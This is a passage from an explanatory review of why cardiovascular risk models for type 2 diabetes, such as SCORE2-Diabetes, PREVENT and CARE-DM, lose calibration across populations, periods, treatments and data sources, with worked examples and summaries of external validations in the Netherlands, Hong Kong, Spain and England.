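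The American Heart Association took the opposite course and left race out of PREVENT, its newer set of risk equations, because including it could suggest that racial differences in risk are inherent. PREVENT can use the deprivation of a patient's neighbourhood instead, which is closer to an actual cause. The older US model, the Pooled Cohort Equations, had separate versions for Black and White patients and used the White version for everyone else. It overestimated risk in Asian and Hispanic patients.

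The argument for keeping ethnicity in risk models is that the available measures of deprivation don't account for all of the difference in risk between ethnic groups. In Singapore, Indian and Chinese residents have similar socioeconomic status, but Indian ethnicity is still an independent risk factor for heart attack. Malay residents are more likely to die of a heart attack outside hospital, even after adjustment for income, education, employment and housing. A model that leaves out ethnicity will therefore predict too little risk for some groups and too much for others. Ching and colleagues also warn that ignoring race entirely may obscure the effects of systemic racism.

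Some objections to adjusting for ethnicity also concern accuracy. Broad ethnic labels conceal large differences, such as those in cardiovascular disease rates among people of Bangladeshi, Pakistani and Indian origin in the UK. The ESC's ethnicity factors also come from a model that already accounts for deprivation. SCORE2 doesn't, so the factors may be too large or too small for it. A factor estimated in one country applies in another only if the ethnic label is associated with the same mix of causes in both. Singapore uses the ethnicity on a person's identity card, which follows that of a parent, and applies the Chinese risk tables to anyone outside its three main groups. It is unclear what a factor estimated from those records would mean for patients in the UK or the US.

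Direct measurements of the underlying causes would be better than ethnicity, but few health systems have them. PREVENT has a deprivation measure, but its developers checked its calibration for Black and White Americans and not for Asian or Hispanic Americans.

### Falling event rates

Risk also changes over time in the same place. *Time Trends in Cardiovascular Event Incidence in New‐Onset Type 2 Diabetes* (Sarabhai and Kostev, 2025) used German general-practice records to compare 10,162 people diagnosed with type 2 diabetes in 2001–2006 with 30,486 diagnosed in 2013–2018. The two groups had the same mix of ages and sexes, and nobody had a previous diagnosis of heart disease or stroke.

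| First diagnosis within five years | 2001–2006 | 2013–2018 | Later risk ÷ earlier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic coronary heart disease | 16.0% | 12.8% | 0.80 |
| Transient ischaemic attack (a brief "mini-stroke") | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.63 |
| Heart attack | 1.9% | 1.7% | 0.89 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 3.6% | 3.4% | 0.94 |

The last column is roughly the O/E ratio that a model would have in the later group if its predictions had been exactly right on average in the earlier one. The falls in heart attack and stroke were small enough to be due to chance. A model that counts chronic coronary disease as an event would therefore have lost calibration much faster than one like SCORE2-Diabetes, which counts only heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

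The trend in people with diabetes can also differ from the trend in everyone else. *Sex-specific trends in incidence of first myocardial infarction* analysed 19,683 first heart attacks in the German region of Augsburg. Between 1985 and 2016, the rate in the whole population fell by a third, from 359 to 236 per 100,000 people per year. Among men with diabetes, it fell only in the last four years. Their rate was 1.40 times that of men without diabetes in 1985–1988, 2.60 times in 1997–2000 and 1.75 times in 2013–2016.

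A model that used the factor of 1.40 throughout, and was kept up to date with the rate in men without diabetes, would have predicted little more than half of the heart attacks among men with diabetes in 1997–2000. Here, diabetes was an exception to the general finding that risk factors have similar relative effects in different places and periods. Narres and colleagues found the same divergence more widely, with the rate of heart attacks falling in almost all of the studies of people without diabetes but in only half of the studies of people with it.

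### Earlier diagnosis

The rates have probably changed partly because doctors now diagnose diabetes earlier. Suppose a town has 1,000 patients diagnosed because of symptoms, with an average risk of 20%. A screening programme then finds another 500 people with mild diabetes and an average risk of 10%. The average risk among diagnosed patients falls to 16.7%, although nobody's risk has changed. A new definition of diabetes can also change the average. One Japanese study from 1988–1993, included in the review by Narres and colleagues, used a fasting glucose threshold of 7.8 mmol/L, while later studies used 7.0 mmol/L.

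Earlier diagnosis changes what age at diagnosis means as a predictor, whereas a difference only in recorded predictors such as HbA1c would be a harmless shift in case mix. In SCORE2-Diabetes, a 60-year-old man diagnosed at 60 has 0.81 times the event rate of one diagnosed at 50, so each five years of earlier diagnosis raises the rate by about 11%. If screening finds diabetes at 55 that symptoms would have revealed at 60, the score will treat the man at 60 as if he had had the disease for five years longer, even though his arteries are the same.

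However, people diagnosed earlier may already have damaged arteries. Sarabhai and Kostev suggest that heart attacks and strokes held steady in Germany because much of the damage happens before diabetes develops, while blood glucose is raised but still below the diagnostic limit.

### Deaths from other causes

The ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event also depends on how often patients die of other causes first. In two hypothetical towns, 2% of surviving patients have a first cardiovascular event each year. Another 1% die of other causes each year in the first town, and 4% in the second. If these rates stay constant, the ten-year cardiovascular risk is 17.3% in the first town and 15.0% in the second. A model developed in the first town would have an O/E ratio of 0.87 in the second, even if patients in both towns had the same cardiovascular health.

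In the SCORE2-Diabetes development data, for every 100 cardiovascular events there were 61 deaths from other causes in the Scottish register, 72 in the English general-practice records and 105 in UK Biobank and the older cohorts, though ages and lengths of follow-up also differed. Allowing for competing deaths, as SCORE2-Diabetes does, gives the right risk for a population with the same death rates as the development data, but doesn't adapt the risk to a population with different death rates.

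The Pooled Cohort Equations make no such allowance, according to *Managing Hypercholesterolemia in Adults Older Than 75 years* (2025), a US consensus statement. A model without it would predict 18.1% in both towns, which is too high for each, and the error would be larger in the town with more deaths.

### Treatment

Preventive drugs can change risk without changing the predictors in the model. Suppose a group of patients has a 20% risk without a drug, and the drug cuts risk by a fifth, to 16%. When researchers develop the model, 10% of the group take the drug, so the average risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 16%, or 19.6%. Later, 50% take it and the average falls to 18.0%. The model still predicts 19.6%, so its O/E ratio is 18.0/19.6, or 0.92. If the model were instead developed in a health system with 50% uptake and used in one with 10%, the ratio would be 1.09.

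This assumes that doctors prescribe the drug regardless of risk. If they first treat the patients in the group whose risk is highest for reasons the model doesn't record, the drug prevents more events and the O/E ratio falls further.

Statins have been widely used for decades, and in trials they reduced risk by about 25%. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, followed 1,678,727 patients in England who had no cardiovascular disease and had never taken a statin. Over a median of 8.9 years, 14% of them (237,806) started one. Many patients with diabetes had probably started already, since average total cholesterol was 4.3 to 4.4 mmol/L in the Scottish and English data behind SCORE2-Diabetes, compared with 5.4 to 5.6 mmol/L in Xu and colleagues' patients.

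Two newer classes of diabetes drug also protect the heart. SGLT2 inhibitors make the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine, and GLP-1 receptor agonists imitate a gut hormone that promotes insulin release and reduces appetite. In pooled trials, mostly of people at high cardiovascular risk, SGLT2 inhibitors reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by about 10% and GLP-1 receptor agonists by about 14%.

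Nine in ten of the SCORE2-Diabetes development patients entered the data in 2008, four years before European regulators approved the first SGLT2 inhibitor. If half of today's patients took an SGLT2 inhibitor and half took a GLP-1 receptor agonist, a model developed before either was in use would have an O/E ratio of about 0.88. (This supposes that the two effects multiply and that taking one drug doesn't make a patient more or less likely to take the other.)

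### When the model itself prompts the treatment

A risk model can also change the outcomes it predicts, because doctors use it to decide which patients to treat. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop in blood pressure. In a later evaluation, the model therefore appears to have overestimated the risk.

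In the earlier example comparing types of shift, half of the 1,600 patients had a risk of 10% and half had a risk of 30%. If doctors use the model to choose whom to treat, and give everyone in the higher-risk group a drug that cuts risk by a fifth, that group has 192 events instead of 240. Preventing those 48 events makes both performance measures worse, lowering the O/E ratio from 1 to 0.85 and the C-statistic from 0.656 to 0.624.

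*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) examines the reverse case, in which models keep their accuracy after deployment while harming patients. If doctors took a high predicted risk as a sign that treatment was futile and withdrew an effective drug, raising the higher-risk group's risk from 30% to 36%, the C-statistic would rise to 0.68.

Correcting the apparent overprediction can then do harm. Suppose a clinic treats everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, using a drug that cuts risk by a quarter. A group with a predicted risk of 12% receives the drug, and 9% have an event. If an analyst then lowers the group's predicted risk to 9%, similar patients will fall below the threshold and go untreated, and their risk will be 12% again. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) lists this among the reasons why a successful validation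 doesn't show that a model will stay accurate, since the original predictions described patients whose care the model had not yet influenced.

### Estimating risk without treatment

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. Most developers exclude patients who already take statins, but others start during follow-up, which lowers the event rate and therefore the risk the model predicts. Ending each patient's follow-up at the first prescription wouldn't solve this. In Xu and colleagues' data, patients who started statins had a higher rate of cardiovascular disease than those who didn't, so removing them at that point would leave a healthier group.

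One solution is a marginal structural model, which gives patients different weights. At each stage of follow-up, researchers estimate how likely each patient was to receive the treatment they received, and give more weight to those whose treatment was unexpected. An untreated patient who had most of the usual reasons for taking a statin then counts for several similar patients who took one. In the weighted data, treatment no longer depends on recorded risk, so the model can estimate the drug's effect and predict patients' risk if they didn't take it.

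*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* (2018) applied the method to 2,974,812 UK patients, of whom 5.7% started a statin during follow-up. Among the patients who didn't start one, a model that ignored statins had a calibration intercept of 0.110, so the odds of an event were about 12% higher than predicted. The marginal structural model's intercept was 0.003. The method requires records of every important reason why doctors prescribe statins. If they prescribe partly because of something unrecorded, such as family history, the estimated effect of the drug will be wrong.

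Xu and colleagues avoided that assumption by taking the effect of statins from trials. They fixed the reduction in risk at 25% from the day a patient started a statin, then estimated the rest of the model. The average predicted risk for 65-year-old men rose from 17.3% to 18.5%, and for women of the same age from 9.9% to 10.4%. Their method instead assumes that statins work equally well for everyone from the first day.

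Such a model is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened to treated patients without their treatment. Xu and colleagues adjusted the follow-up times of statin users to what they would have been without the drug, again using the 25% figure. The C-statistic rose slightly, from 0.739 to 0.741 in men, but this test can't show whether the 25% figure is right, because the model and the test both assume it.

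The correction changed few decisions at the UK treatment threshold of 10%. Every man over 69 and every woman over 76 was above the threshold whether or not the model allowed for statins. The correction would matter more in a population where more patients start treatment during follow-up, or where the threshold lies closer to most patients' risk.

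## How can a change of data source alter the predictions?

A patient's predicted risk can change when he moves to another health system, even if his health and treatment stay the same. A model uses only his record, and the two systems may measure him differently, store the results differently or omit different information.

### From the consultation to the model's input

A model can be applied to the newly diagnosed 60-year-old man, whose SCORE2-Diabetes risk was 7.4% before regional adjustment, only if his record shows that he has type 2 diabetes. Records store diagnoses as codes, and one condition usually has several, so researchers draw up a code list of those they will accept. In *Assuring AI Safety for Managing Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, Ozturk (2025) took all the relevant codes for English general-practice records from OpenCodelists, a public library of such lists.

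Other projects use different rules to identify patients with diabetes. *Adaptation of risk prediction equations for cardiovascular outcomes*, a study of two Taiwanese hospitals, required two diagnosis records within a year and an earlier HbA1c measurement. *Development and validation of the CARE-DM model to predict the cardiovascular risk* accepted a diagnosis, a diabetes drug or a blood test result above the diagnostic limit. A patient with a single diagnosis record would therefore qualify under the CARE-DM rule but not the Taiwanese one. Patients who qualify on one blood test probably have milder disease, so including them lowers the group's average risk, as screening does.

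Laboratories report measurements in different units, so an HbA1c of 50 mmol/mol in one country is reported as 6.7% in another. Mixing up units often produces an impossible value, which a simple range check will catch. Measurement differences that leave the value plausible are harder to notice.

Research staff, for example, usually let a patient rest for several minutes before measuring blood pressure, then average two or three readings. A busy clinic may take one reading as soon as the patient sits down, and this tends to be higher. An extra 10 mmHg raises the man's predicted event rate by about 7%, based on the published SCORE2-Diabetes hazard ratios.

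Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, age and sex, and they don't all use the same equation. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 106 µmol/L, the widely used 2009 CKD-EPI equation gives 65, or 76 if the laboratory applies its adjustment for Black patients. The 2021 revision, which dropped that adjustment, gives 69 regardless of race.

HbA1c readings can be inaccurate in people with haemoglobin variants such as sickle cell trait. Some variants interfere with particular laboratory methods, so two laboratories can report different values for the same blood. Conditions that shorten the life of red blood cells lower HbA1c whatever the method, because the haemoglobin has had less time to pick up glucose. Many of these conditions are more common in people with African, Mediterranean or South-East Asian ancestry, so errors are also more common in these groups. If the man's HbA1c were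 measured as 40 instead of 50, his predicted event rate would be about 10% too low.

Even a correct measurement can come from the wrong date. Suppose the man's HbA1c was 70 at diagnosis and fell to 50 after six months of treatment. Software that uses the value nearest to diagnosis will predict an event rate 23% higher than software that uses the latest value. If the first system also uses the higher blood pressure reading, his predicted risk before regional adjustment is 9.6%, compared with 7.4% in the second system.

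Researchers often have little choice about the baseline date. One Swiss cohort in the CARE-DM study had no HbA1c measurements until its second follow-up, so the developers had to use that follow-up as the baseline. For an American cohort, they used the sixth year because the original HbA1c measurements may have contained errors.

### Random error in a predictor

Random error has a different effect from a reading that is always too high. It makes some patients' values too high and others' too low, and this changes the calibration slope. The effect depends on the reliability of the measurement:

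reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Suppose researchers develop a model from careful averages of blood pressure readings, which have almost no error, and a clinic then uses it with single readings. Many of the clinic's highest readings are high partly by chance, so those patients' true pressures are closer to the average. If true pressure has a standard deviation of 15 mmHg between patients and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the reliability of the readings (the share of their variance due to true differences between patients) is 225/325, or 0.69. If blood pressure were the only predictor, the calibration slope would also be about 0.69, so the predictions would be too extreme.

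In the opposite case, a model developed on single readings and used with careful averages would have a calibration slope of about 1/0.69, or 1.44. If both settings had the same amount of error, the slope would stay at 1, because the hazard ratio estimated in development would already allow for that error. A model's calibration can therefore worsen when a clinic starts measuring more carefully.

Luijken and colleagues found that changing how predictors were measured affected the performance of prediction models in real clinical examples. *mecor* (2021) cites their work in describing software that corrects for measurement error.

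### Counting heart attacks

The outcome also has to come from a record. Suppose a model predicts 100 heart attacks among 1,000 patients over ten years, and 100 occur. Fifteen of these patients die before reaching a hospital. The other 85 survive, 75 after treatment at the local hospital and ten after treatment elsewhere. In this invented example, the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) depends on which records an analyst searches.

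| Source of outcomes | Heart attacks counted | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Local hospital's codes | 75 | 0.75 |
| General-practice codes, which miss the 15 deaths and 15 of the survivors | 70 | 0.70 |
| Patients' own reports (60 real heart attacks and 15 cases of angina) | 75 | 0.75 |
| Death register alone | 15 | 0.15 |
| All hospitals' codes and the death register | 100 | 1.00 |

Trials and many cohort studies use adjudication, in which a committee of doctors checks each suspected event against a fixed definition. The committee would remove the 15 cases of angina but couldn't add heart attacks that nobody had reported to it. Counts can also be too high. When a patient changes practice, for example, a code for an old heart attack may enter the new record with the date of registration, so that it looks like a new one.

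An analyst who trusted the local hospital's codes would conclude that the model overpredicts and might cut every predicted risk by a quarter. Some patients would then wrongly fall below the treatment threshold.

Published studies differ in the same way. The Taiwanese study identified heart attacks and strokes from codes for hospital admissions and emergency visits, so it would have missed sudden deaths at home. The CARE-DM developers wanted to include only people without previous cardiovascular disease, but only two of their four cohorts recorded whether participants had a history of narrowed leg arteries.

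### When the test order carries information

Many values in a health record are missing because nobody ordered the test. According to *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), the decision to take a measurement varies between hospitals and even between doctors. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) calls it selective measurement when that decision depends on the patient's characteristics or disease. In such cases, whether a value is recorded gives information about the patient's risk.

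Suppose the doctors at one clinic order a heart test only when something worries them. The 200 patients they test have an average risk of 30%, and the other 800 have an average risk of 10%. A model that uses "test ordered" as a predictor can separate these groups without the test result.

The model is then used at two other clinics with the same kinds of patients, whose average risk is 14%. One clinic tests everyone once a year, so the model predicts 30% for every patient and the O/E ratio is 0.47. The other has no equipment for the test, so the model predicts 10% for every patient and the O/E ratio is 1.4. The predictions are wrong at both clinics because they reflect how the clinic where the model was developed ordered the test. The C-statistic is 0.5 at each clinic because all its patients get the same prediction.

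Leaving out the "test ordered" predictor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the developers used the test result instead and dropped everyone without one, they would be fitting the model only to the 200 patients whose doctors had been worried about them. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* is about how well a model fitted to such a selected group applies to the whole target population.

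Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) report in *Mind the data gap* that missing data also affect the prognoses that large language models give.

Gaps in health records can also reflect poor access to care. Because real records rarely show how much data is missing, researchers writing for Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, deleted data from real records to simulate different levels of access. The deletions affected models' predictions of future diabetes and hypertension diagnoses more for Black patients than for white patients.

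### Filling the gaps

Most models need a value for every predictor, so developers fill gaps in the data with estimates, which is called imputation. How well this works depends on why the values are missing. Values are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the patients, as when a laboratory loses a batch of samples. They are missing at random if other recorded data explain the gaps, and missing not at random if the gaps depend on something unrecorded, such as the missing value itself.

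Three common methods of handling missing data illustrate what can happen when the pattern of missing values changes. Suppose the average HbA1c in the development data was 50, with a few values missing completely at random. At a new clinic, the patients without an HbA1c are mostly those who miss appointments, and their true average is 70.

Mean imputation gives each of these patients the average from the development data, which is 50. Nearest-neighbour imputation averages the HbA1c of patients with similar recorded values, such as age and weight. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values from a statistical model, repeats the analysis with each one and pools the results. The table uses the SCORE2-Diabetes hazard ratio for HbA1c in a 60-year-old man, with invented values for the last two methods.

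| Method | HbA1c filled in | Error in predicted event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 19% too low |
| Nearest-neighbour | 58 | 12% too low |
| Multiple imputation | 48, 58 and 68 | 11% too low on average |

Nearest-neighbour and multiple imputation recover part of the difference because patients with poorly controlled diabetes resemble each other in other ways. Neither can recover the part that the recorded data don't explain. Multiple imputation also shows how uncertain the missing value is, but its average is hardly better here.

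Missing data also cause a practical problem when a doctor uses the model. The CARE-DM developers followed standard advice and included each patient's outcome when they imputed missing predictors. A new patient's outcome isn't known yet, so the clinic has to use another method. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such methods fit together across the stages of producing a model. *Handling missing data*, a University of Manchester thesis, cites emerging advice that a validation should fill gaps using only the development data, in a way that would also work for a new patient.

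### The Bradford hypertension predictor

*The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) treats missing data as a safety problem in a model for people with type 2 diabetes. The model classifies patients as being at high or low risk of hypertension over a period such as the next six months, and a clinician considers the result when talking with the patient. A false alarm could lead to unnecessary drugs, with side effects ranging from dizziness to dangerous swelling. If the model misses a case, high blood pressure could go untreated and lead to a heart attack or stroke.

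The data came from Connected Bradford, a database that links health records from across the city. The dataset had over 42,000 rows, each describing a visit, and over 14,000 variables. A typical variable was missing more than half its values, because clinics recorded different things and patients missed appointments. Patients with a long history had many rows and new patients only a few, and the researchers asked whether this would bias the model.

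The researchers kept the 20 most frequently recorded variables related to type 2 diabetes and filled in missing values by bag imputation, which uses many decision trees to predict each one from the patient's other values. They then rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1 and trained several types of model, including neural networks and random forests. Body mass index (BMI) was the most important predictor. The researchers noted that some of the other predictors may have been effects of hypertension rather than warning signs of it.

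To look for hazards, they adapted Hazop, a method from the chemical industry in which engineers apply standard guidewords to each flow in a plant and ask what could go wrong. Here the flow was the data going into training. These are some of the problems they identified for BMI:

| Guideword | Problem in the training data | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | An ethnic group is absent | The model is neither trained nor tested properly for that group |
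| Part of | BMI is missing from some records | Predictions are poor for patients with high or low BMI, depending on the imputation method |
| More | Most patients have a high BMI | Predictions are less accurate for patients with a low BMI |
| Early/before and more | BMI is out of date by the time of diagnosis | The model underestimates the likelihood of hypertension |

The proposed remedies included sampling patients across the whole range of BMI, using measurements taken close to diagnosis, having an expert review the database and showing clinicians similar patients from the training data. The researchers acknowledged that the database is too large to review manually without some automation, and that confidentiality prevents clinicians from seeing other patients' raw records.

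The analysis usefully lists what can go wrong, but the effects it describes are expert judgements, and the paper reports no accuracy figures to test them. It also covers only gaps in the training data. The researchers suggested a similar analysis for values missing from a patient's record when the model is used, which is the situation a new health system would create. Their clinical expert added that a missing value can itself be a warning, since the patient may have missed an appointment because of another illness. Imputation hides that warning unless the model also records which values were missing.

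A companion paper, *Predicting Progression of Type 2 Diabetes Using Primary Care Data* (Ozturk, Lawton and colleagues, 2023), does report results for predicting hypertension from the same database. It used data on 43,000 patients and filled in missing values with column averages. The combined model was 95.25% accurate, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A random forest was 95.04% accurate with a kappa of 0, as expected if it put every patient in the larger class. If it did, the combined model's accuracy and kappa imply that the combined model identified only about 15% of the smaller class, presumably the high-risk patients.

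The outcome in the companion paper was whether a patient was high-risk, which Ozturk and colleagues defined as having an average blood pressure above 140/90 mmHg over seven days. If another health system measured blood pressure differently, the outcome would therefore change as well as the predictors.

### Accuracy as more values go missing

The York group measured the problem in a 2025 follow-up, *Does Not Impute!*, this time with a model that predicts heart attacks. They varied the share of missing values in one important predictor at a time. Ozturk reprints the results in his thesis, and this table gives the accuracy for four of the five predictors.

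| Share missing | BMI | Triglyceride | HbA1c | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| 40% | 66.5% | 68.9% | 69.8% | 82.2% |
| 80% | 56.3% | 60.4% | 64.5% | 66.1% |

Accuracy fell sharply at a different level of missing data for each predictor. The largest drop came between 10% and 20% missing for BMI, and between 30% and 40% for HbA1c. A single limit on missing data would therefore be too strict for some predictors and too lax for others.

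The falls in accuracy are surprisingly large. Accuracy dropped to 56.3% with a fifth of the BMI values still present, yet even a model with no BMI values would still have the other predictors. Accuracy also fell, though by less, when values for each of the other predictors were missing, and the predictors can't all carry most of the information. The imputed values may have made the model perform worse than one built without the affected predictor. The published figures have no confidence intervals, and accuracy doesn't measure calibration, so the figures are better evidence that missing values can do serious damage than of how much damage to expect elsewhere.

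The follow-up data included a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. Ozturk points out that patients in deprived areas may have less access to care and therefore more gaps in their records, and that filling in missing values the same way for everyone may then bias the model. For his later heart-attack classifier, he dropped variables with more than 10% of values missing. A variable that meets this limit in Bradford may be missing far more often in another city.

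### What a common data model fixes

A common data model is a shared format for health records. The best known is OMOP, which originated in the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership. Each hospital converts its records into the same tables and translates its local codes into standard ones. Researchers can then run the same program at every hospital without moving patients' records, and they can check units and code lists consistently.

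A common data format can't supply information that a hospital never recorded, and it doesn't change how staff take blood pressure or decide whom to test. Translation can also lose detail when a local code has no exact equivalent. Even when records are in the right format, the systems that supply them can still cause problems. *Unintended adverse consequences of a clinical decision support system* (Stone, 2017) describes two failures involving external systems that fed data into the software.

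When sources differ in what they record, researchers have to drop a predictor or assume its missing values. The CARE-DM developers left out systolic blood pressure, a standard cardiovascular risk factor, because some of their cohorts had no data on it. The Taiwanese researchers designed their own common data model for the two hospitals, but one had no records of smoking or haemoglobin. They treated all 20,313 of its patients as non-smokers with a haemoglobin of 12.5 g/dL, the other hospital's approximate average. Neither hospital could establish when patients' diabetes had begun, so the researchers assumed a duration of five years for everyone.

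CHIME, a set of risk equations from Hong Kong, needed different corrections at the two hospitals even though both used the same data format and the same program. After recalibration, a predicted heart-attack risk of 5% became 2.3% at one hospital and 1.4% at the other, which had no smoking data. Treating smokers as non-smokers should lower their predicted risks, so that assumption can't explain why the second hospital's predictions needed the larger cut. Its patients may have had fewer heart attacks, or more of them may have gone to other hospitals for treatment. Using a shared format doesn't resolve this, because the hospital's records don't include heart attacks treated elsewhere.

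## How well have these models performed in new populations?

In published tests on people with type 2 diabetes, cardiovascular risk models usually rank patients only moderately well, with C-statistics mostly between 0.6 and 0.7. Their calibration varies much more. Some scores have predicted close to the right number of events in a new country without adjustment, while others have predicted more than twice as many heart attacks as occurred.

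### SCORE2-Diabetes in the Netherlands

*External validation of SCORE2-Diabetes in The Netherlands across various socioeconomic levels* (Alfaraj, Kist and colleagues, 2024) used general-practice records from 26,544 people with type 2 diabetes in South Holland, linked to national data on income, country of origin and causes of death. The patients were 40 to 79 years old, had no previous cardiovascular disease and were registered between 2007 and 2023. During up to ten years of follow-up, 2,518 patients had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death, and 2,450 died of other causes.

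The researchers tested the version of SCORE2-Diabetes for low-risk countries without changing it.

| Country of origin | O/E ratio, men | O/E ratio, women | C-statistic, men | C-statistic, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Elsewhere | 1.121 | 1.100 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| All | 1.035 | 1.069 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Income made a larger difference than origin. The O/E ratio was about 1.2 for patients in the lowest fifth of national household incomes and 0.9 for those in the highest fifth. Among patients of Dutch origin, the score underpredicted risk at low incomes and overpredicted it at high incomes. The other patients, who came from many countries, showed no clear trend. With an O/E ratio of 1.2, a group of low-income patients with a predicted risk of 8.5% would have a true risk of 10.2%, and a clinic that treats patients at a predicted risk of 10% or more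 would wrongly leave them untreated.

The raw totals in the paper seem to contradict these ratios. The model predicted 2,899 events and only 2,518 were recorded, which gives a ratio of 0.87 and suggests overprediction. Alfaraj and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but it probably comes from incomplete follow-up. The predictions cover ten years for every patient, but half had nine years of follow-up or less and a quarter had five or less. The raw count therefore leaves out events that happened after follow-up ended.

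A rough calculation supports this explanation. The published quartiles fit an average follow-up of 7 to 7.5 years. If cardiovascular events and other deaths had continued at the same rates for ten years, 11.2% to 11.9% of patients would have had a cardiovascular event. The average predicted risk was 10.9%, so the O/E ratio would be 1.03 to 1.09, in line with the published ratios.

The confidence intervals are a more serious problem. The paper gives an interval of 1.029 to 1.042 for all men, but chance variation in 1,462 events produces a margin of about 5% in either direction, so the overall result for men is compatible with perfect calibration. If men from other countries had about 450 of those events, in proportion to their numbers, their ratio of 1.121 would have a margin of about 9%, so underprediction is likely but its size is uncertain. The gap between the lowest and highest incomes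 is too large for chance to plausibly explain.

Although the model was well calibrated, 726 of the 2,518 events (29%) occurred in patients with a predicted risk under 10%, a typical treatment threshold. This shows how limited the model's ability is to separate patients who will have events from those who won't. The predictions weren't necessarily wrong, since a large group of people at 7% risk will have many events between them.

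### SCORE2-Diabetes in Sweden and Hong Kong

Pennells and colleagues' own external validation covered four countries, but Sweden accounted for 168,585 of the 217,036 people and nine in ten of the events. According to the medical news site medizinonline, the C-statistic was 0.670 in the Swedish diabetes register, compared with 0.704 in the Scottish development data and 0.733 in the English data. The review *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction in Older Adults* reports C-statistics from 0.658 to 0.688 across the four external cohorts. Pennells and colleagues described calibration as satisfactory after their regional adjustment.

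The largest test outside Europe is from Hong Kong. In *External validation of SCORE2-Diabetes in Hong Kong across age and CKD groups*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues studied 108,726 patients aged 40 to 89 who entered the dataset between 2009 and 2011. Over an average of 8.6 years, 14,644 had a cardiovascular event. The C-statistic was 0.704 in men and 0.734 in women, higher than in the Netherlands or Sweden.

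Hong Kong counts as a low-risk region, but the low-risk version of the score underestimated risk by 17.3% in men and 11.6% in women. The version without regional adjustment was within 1% of the observed risk for both sexes. (A second abstract of the same study, *External Validation of SCORE2-Diabetes in Hong Kong* (2026), reports a 0.6% overestimate in women where the first reports a 0.6% underestimate, a difference too small to matter.) The unadjusted version may fit only by coincidence, because it reflects average risk in the British and European data used to develop it, not risk in Hong Kong.

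SCORE2-Diabetes ranked patients by risk less accurately within narrower groups. C-statistics ranged from 0.619 to 0.694 for patients aged 40 to 69 and for those with good or mildly reduced kidney function, but fell below 0.6 for patients aged 70 or over and for those with moderate to severe kidney disease. Part of this fall is a case-mix effect, because patients of about the same age differ less in risk. The score may also fit older people less well. *Development and validation of the CARE-DM model to predict the cardiovascular risk* describes it as valid only for ages 40 to 69.

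CARE-DM, designed for people aged 65 and over, had a C-statistic of only 0.65 in internal validation. Its developers call for an independent external test before doctors use it.

### Many scores tested on the same patients

The C-statistic depends on how varied the patients are, so scores tested on different patients are hard to compare. Three European studies each avoided this problem by testing many scores on the same people.

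*External validation of cardiovascular risk scores in patients with Type 2 diabetes* (Enguita Germán, Ballesteros-Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 scores on the CARDIANA cohort of 20,793 people in Navarra, Spain, with type 2 diabetes and no previous cardiovascular disease. Within five years, 991 of them had an event. All 18 scores discriminated moderately. The best included SCORE2-Diabetes, several other diabetes scores and the fuller version of PREVENT, which includes HbA1c.

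Most of the scores needed recalibration before their predictions matched the observed risks. The exceptions were the SCORE2 models, ADVANCE (from an international diabetes trial) and DIAL2 (which estimates lifetime risk in people with diabetes). This is good evidence that SCORE2-Diabetes works in another low-risk European region. The main limitation is that follow-up lasted five years. Doctors use the score to predict ten-year risk, and its calibration over the second five years can't be tested in this cohort.

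*Cardiovascular risk prediction in type 2 diabetes* (Dziopa, Asselbergs and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 older scores on 168,871 patients in England, following them for up to ten years from diagnosis. In that time, 29,025 had a cardiovascular event. The C-statistics were all between 0.62 and 0.67. The best score, an earlier version of SCORE2 for the general population, used six predictors, and QRISK3, which used 19, did no better.

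Calibration was much worse. The calibration slopes ranged from 0.38 to 0.74, so every score gave predictions that were too extreme. The intercepts ranged from −1.89 to 2.26, so one score's predicted odds had to be divided by 6.6 and another's multiplied by 9.6 to match the overall number of events.

Some of this error comes from a mismatch in outcomes rather than the change of population. The researchers counted heart attacks, strokes, other ischaemic heart disease and narrowed leg arteries as events, but some of the scores predict only strokes or only heart failure. A stroke score will predict far fewer events than the researchers counted, even if it predicts strokes accurately. The low slopes are harder to explain this way. When the researchers added heart failure and atrial fibrillation to the outcome, QRISK3 had an intercept of −0.05, which means its predictions were almost exactly right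 on average, but its slope was still only 0.72.

Dziopa and colleagues also found that scores designed for people with diabetes ranked patients no better than scores for the general population, whereas Enguita Germán and colleagues found that scores with diabetes-related predictors did better. Two features of the English study by Dziopa and colleagues likely explain the disagreement. HbA1c was missing for 55% of patients, and imputed values would make it less useful as a predictor. The study also predates SCORE2-Diabetes and DIAL2. Even so, the advantage of including diabetes-related predictors is probably small. In Pennells and colleagues' own external validation, the C-statistic was 0.009 to 0.031 higher for SCORE2-Diabetes than for SCORE2.

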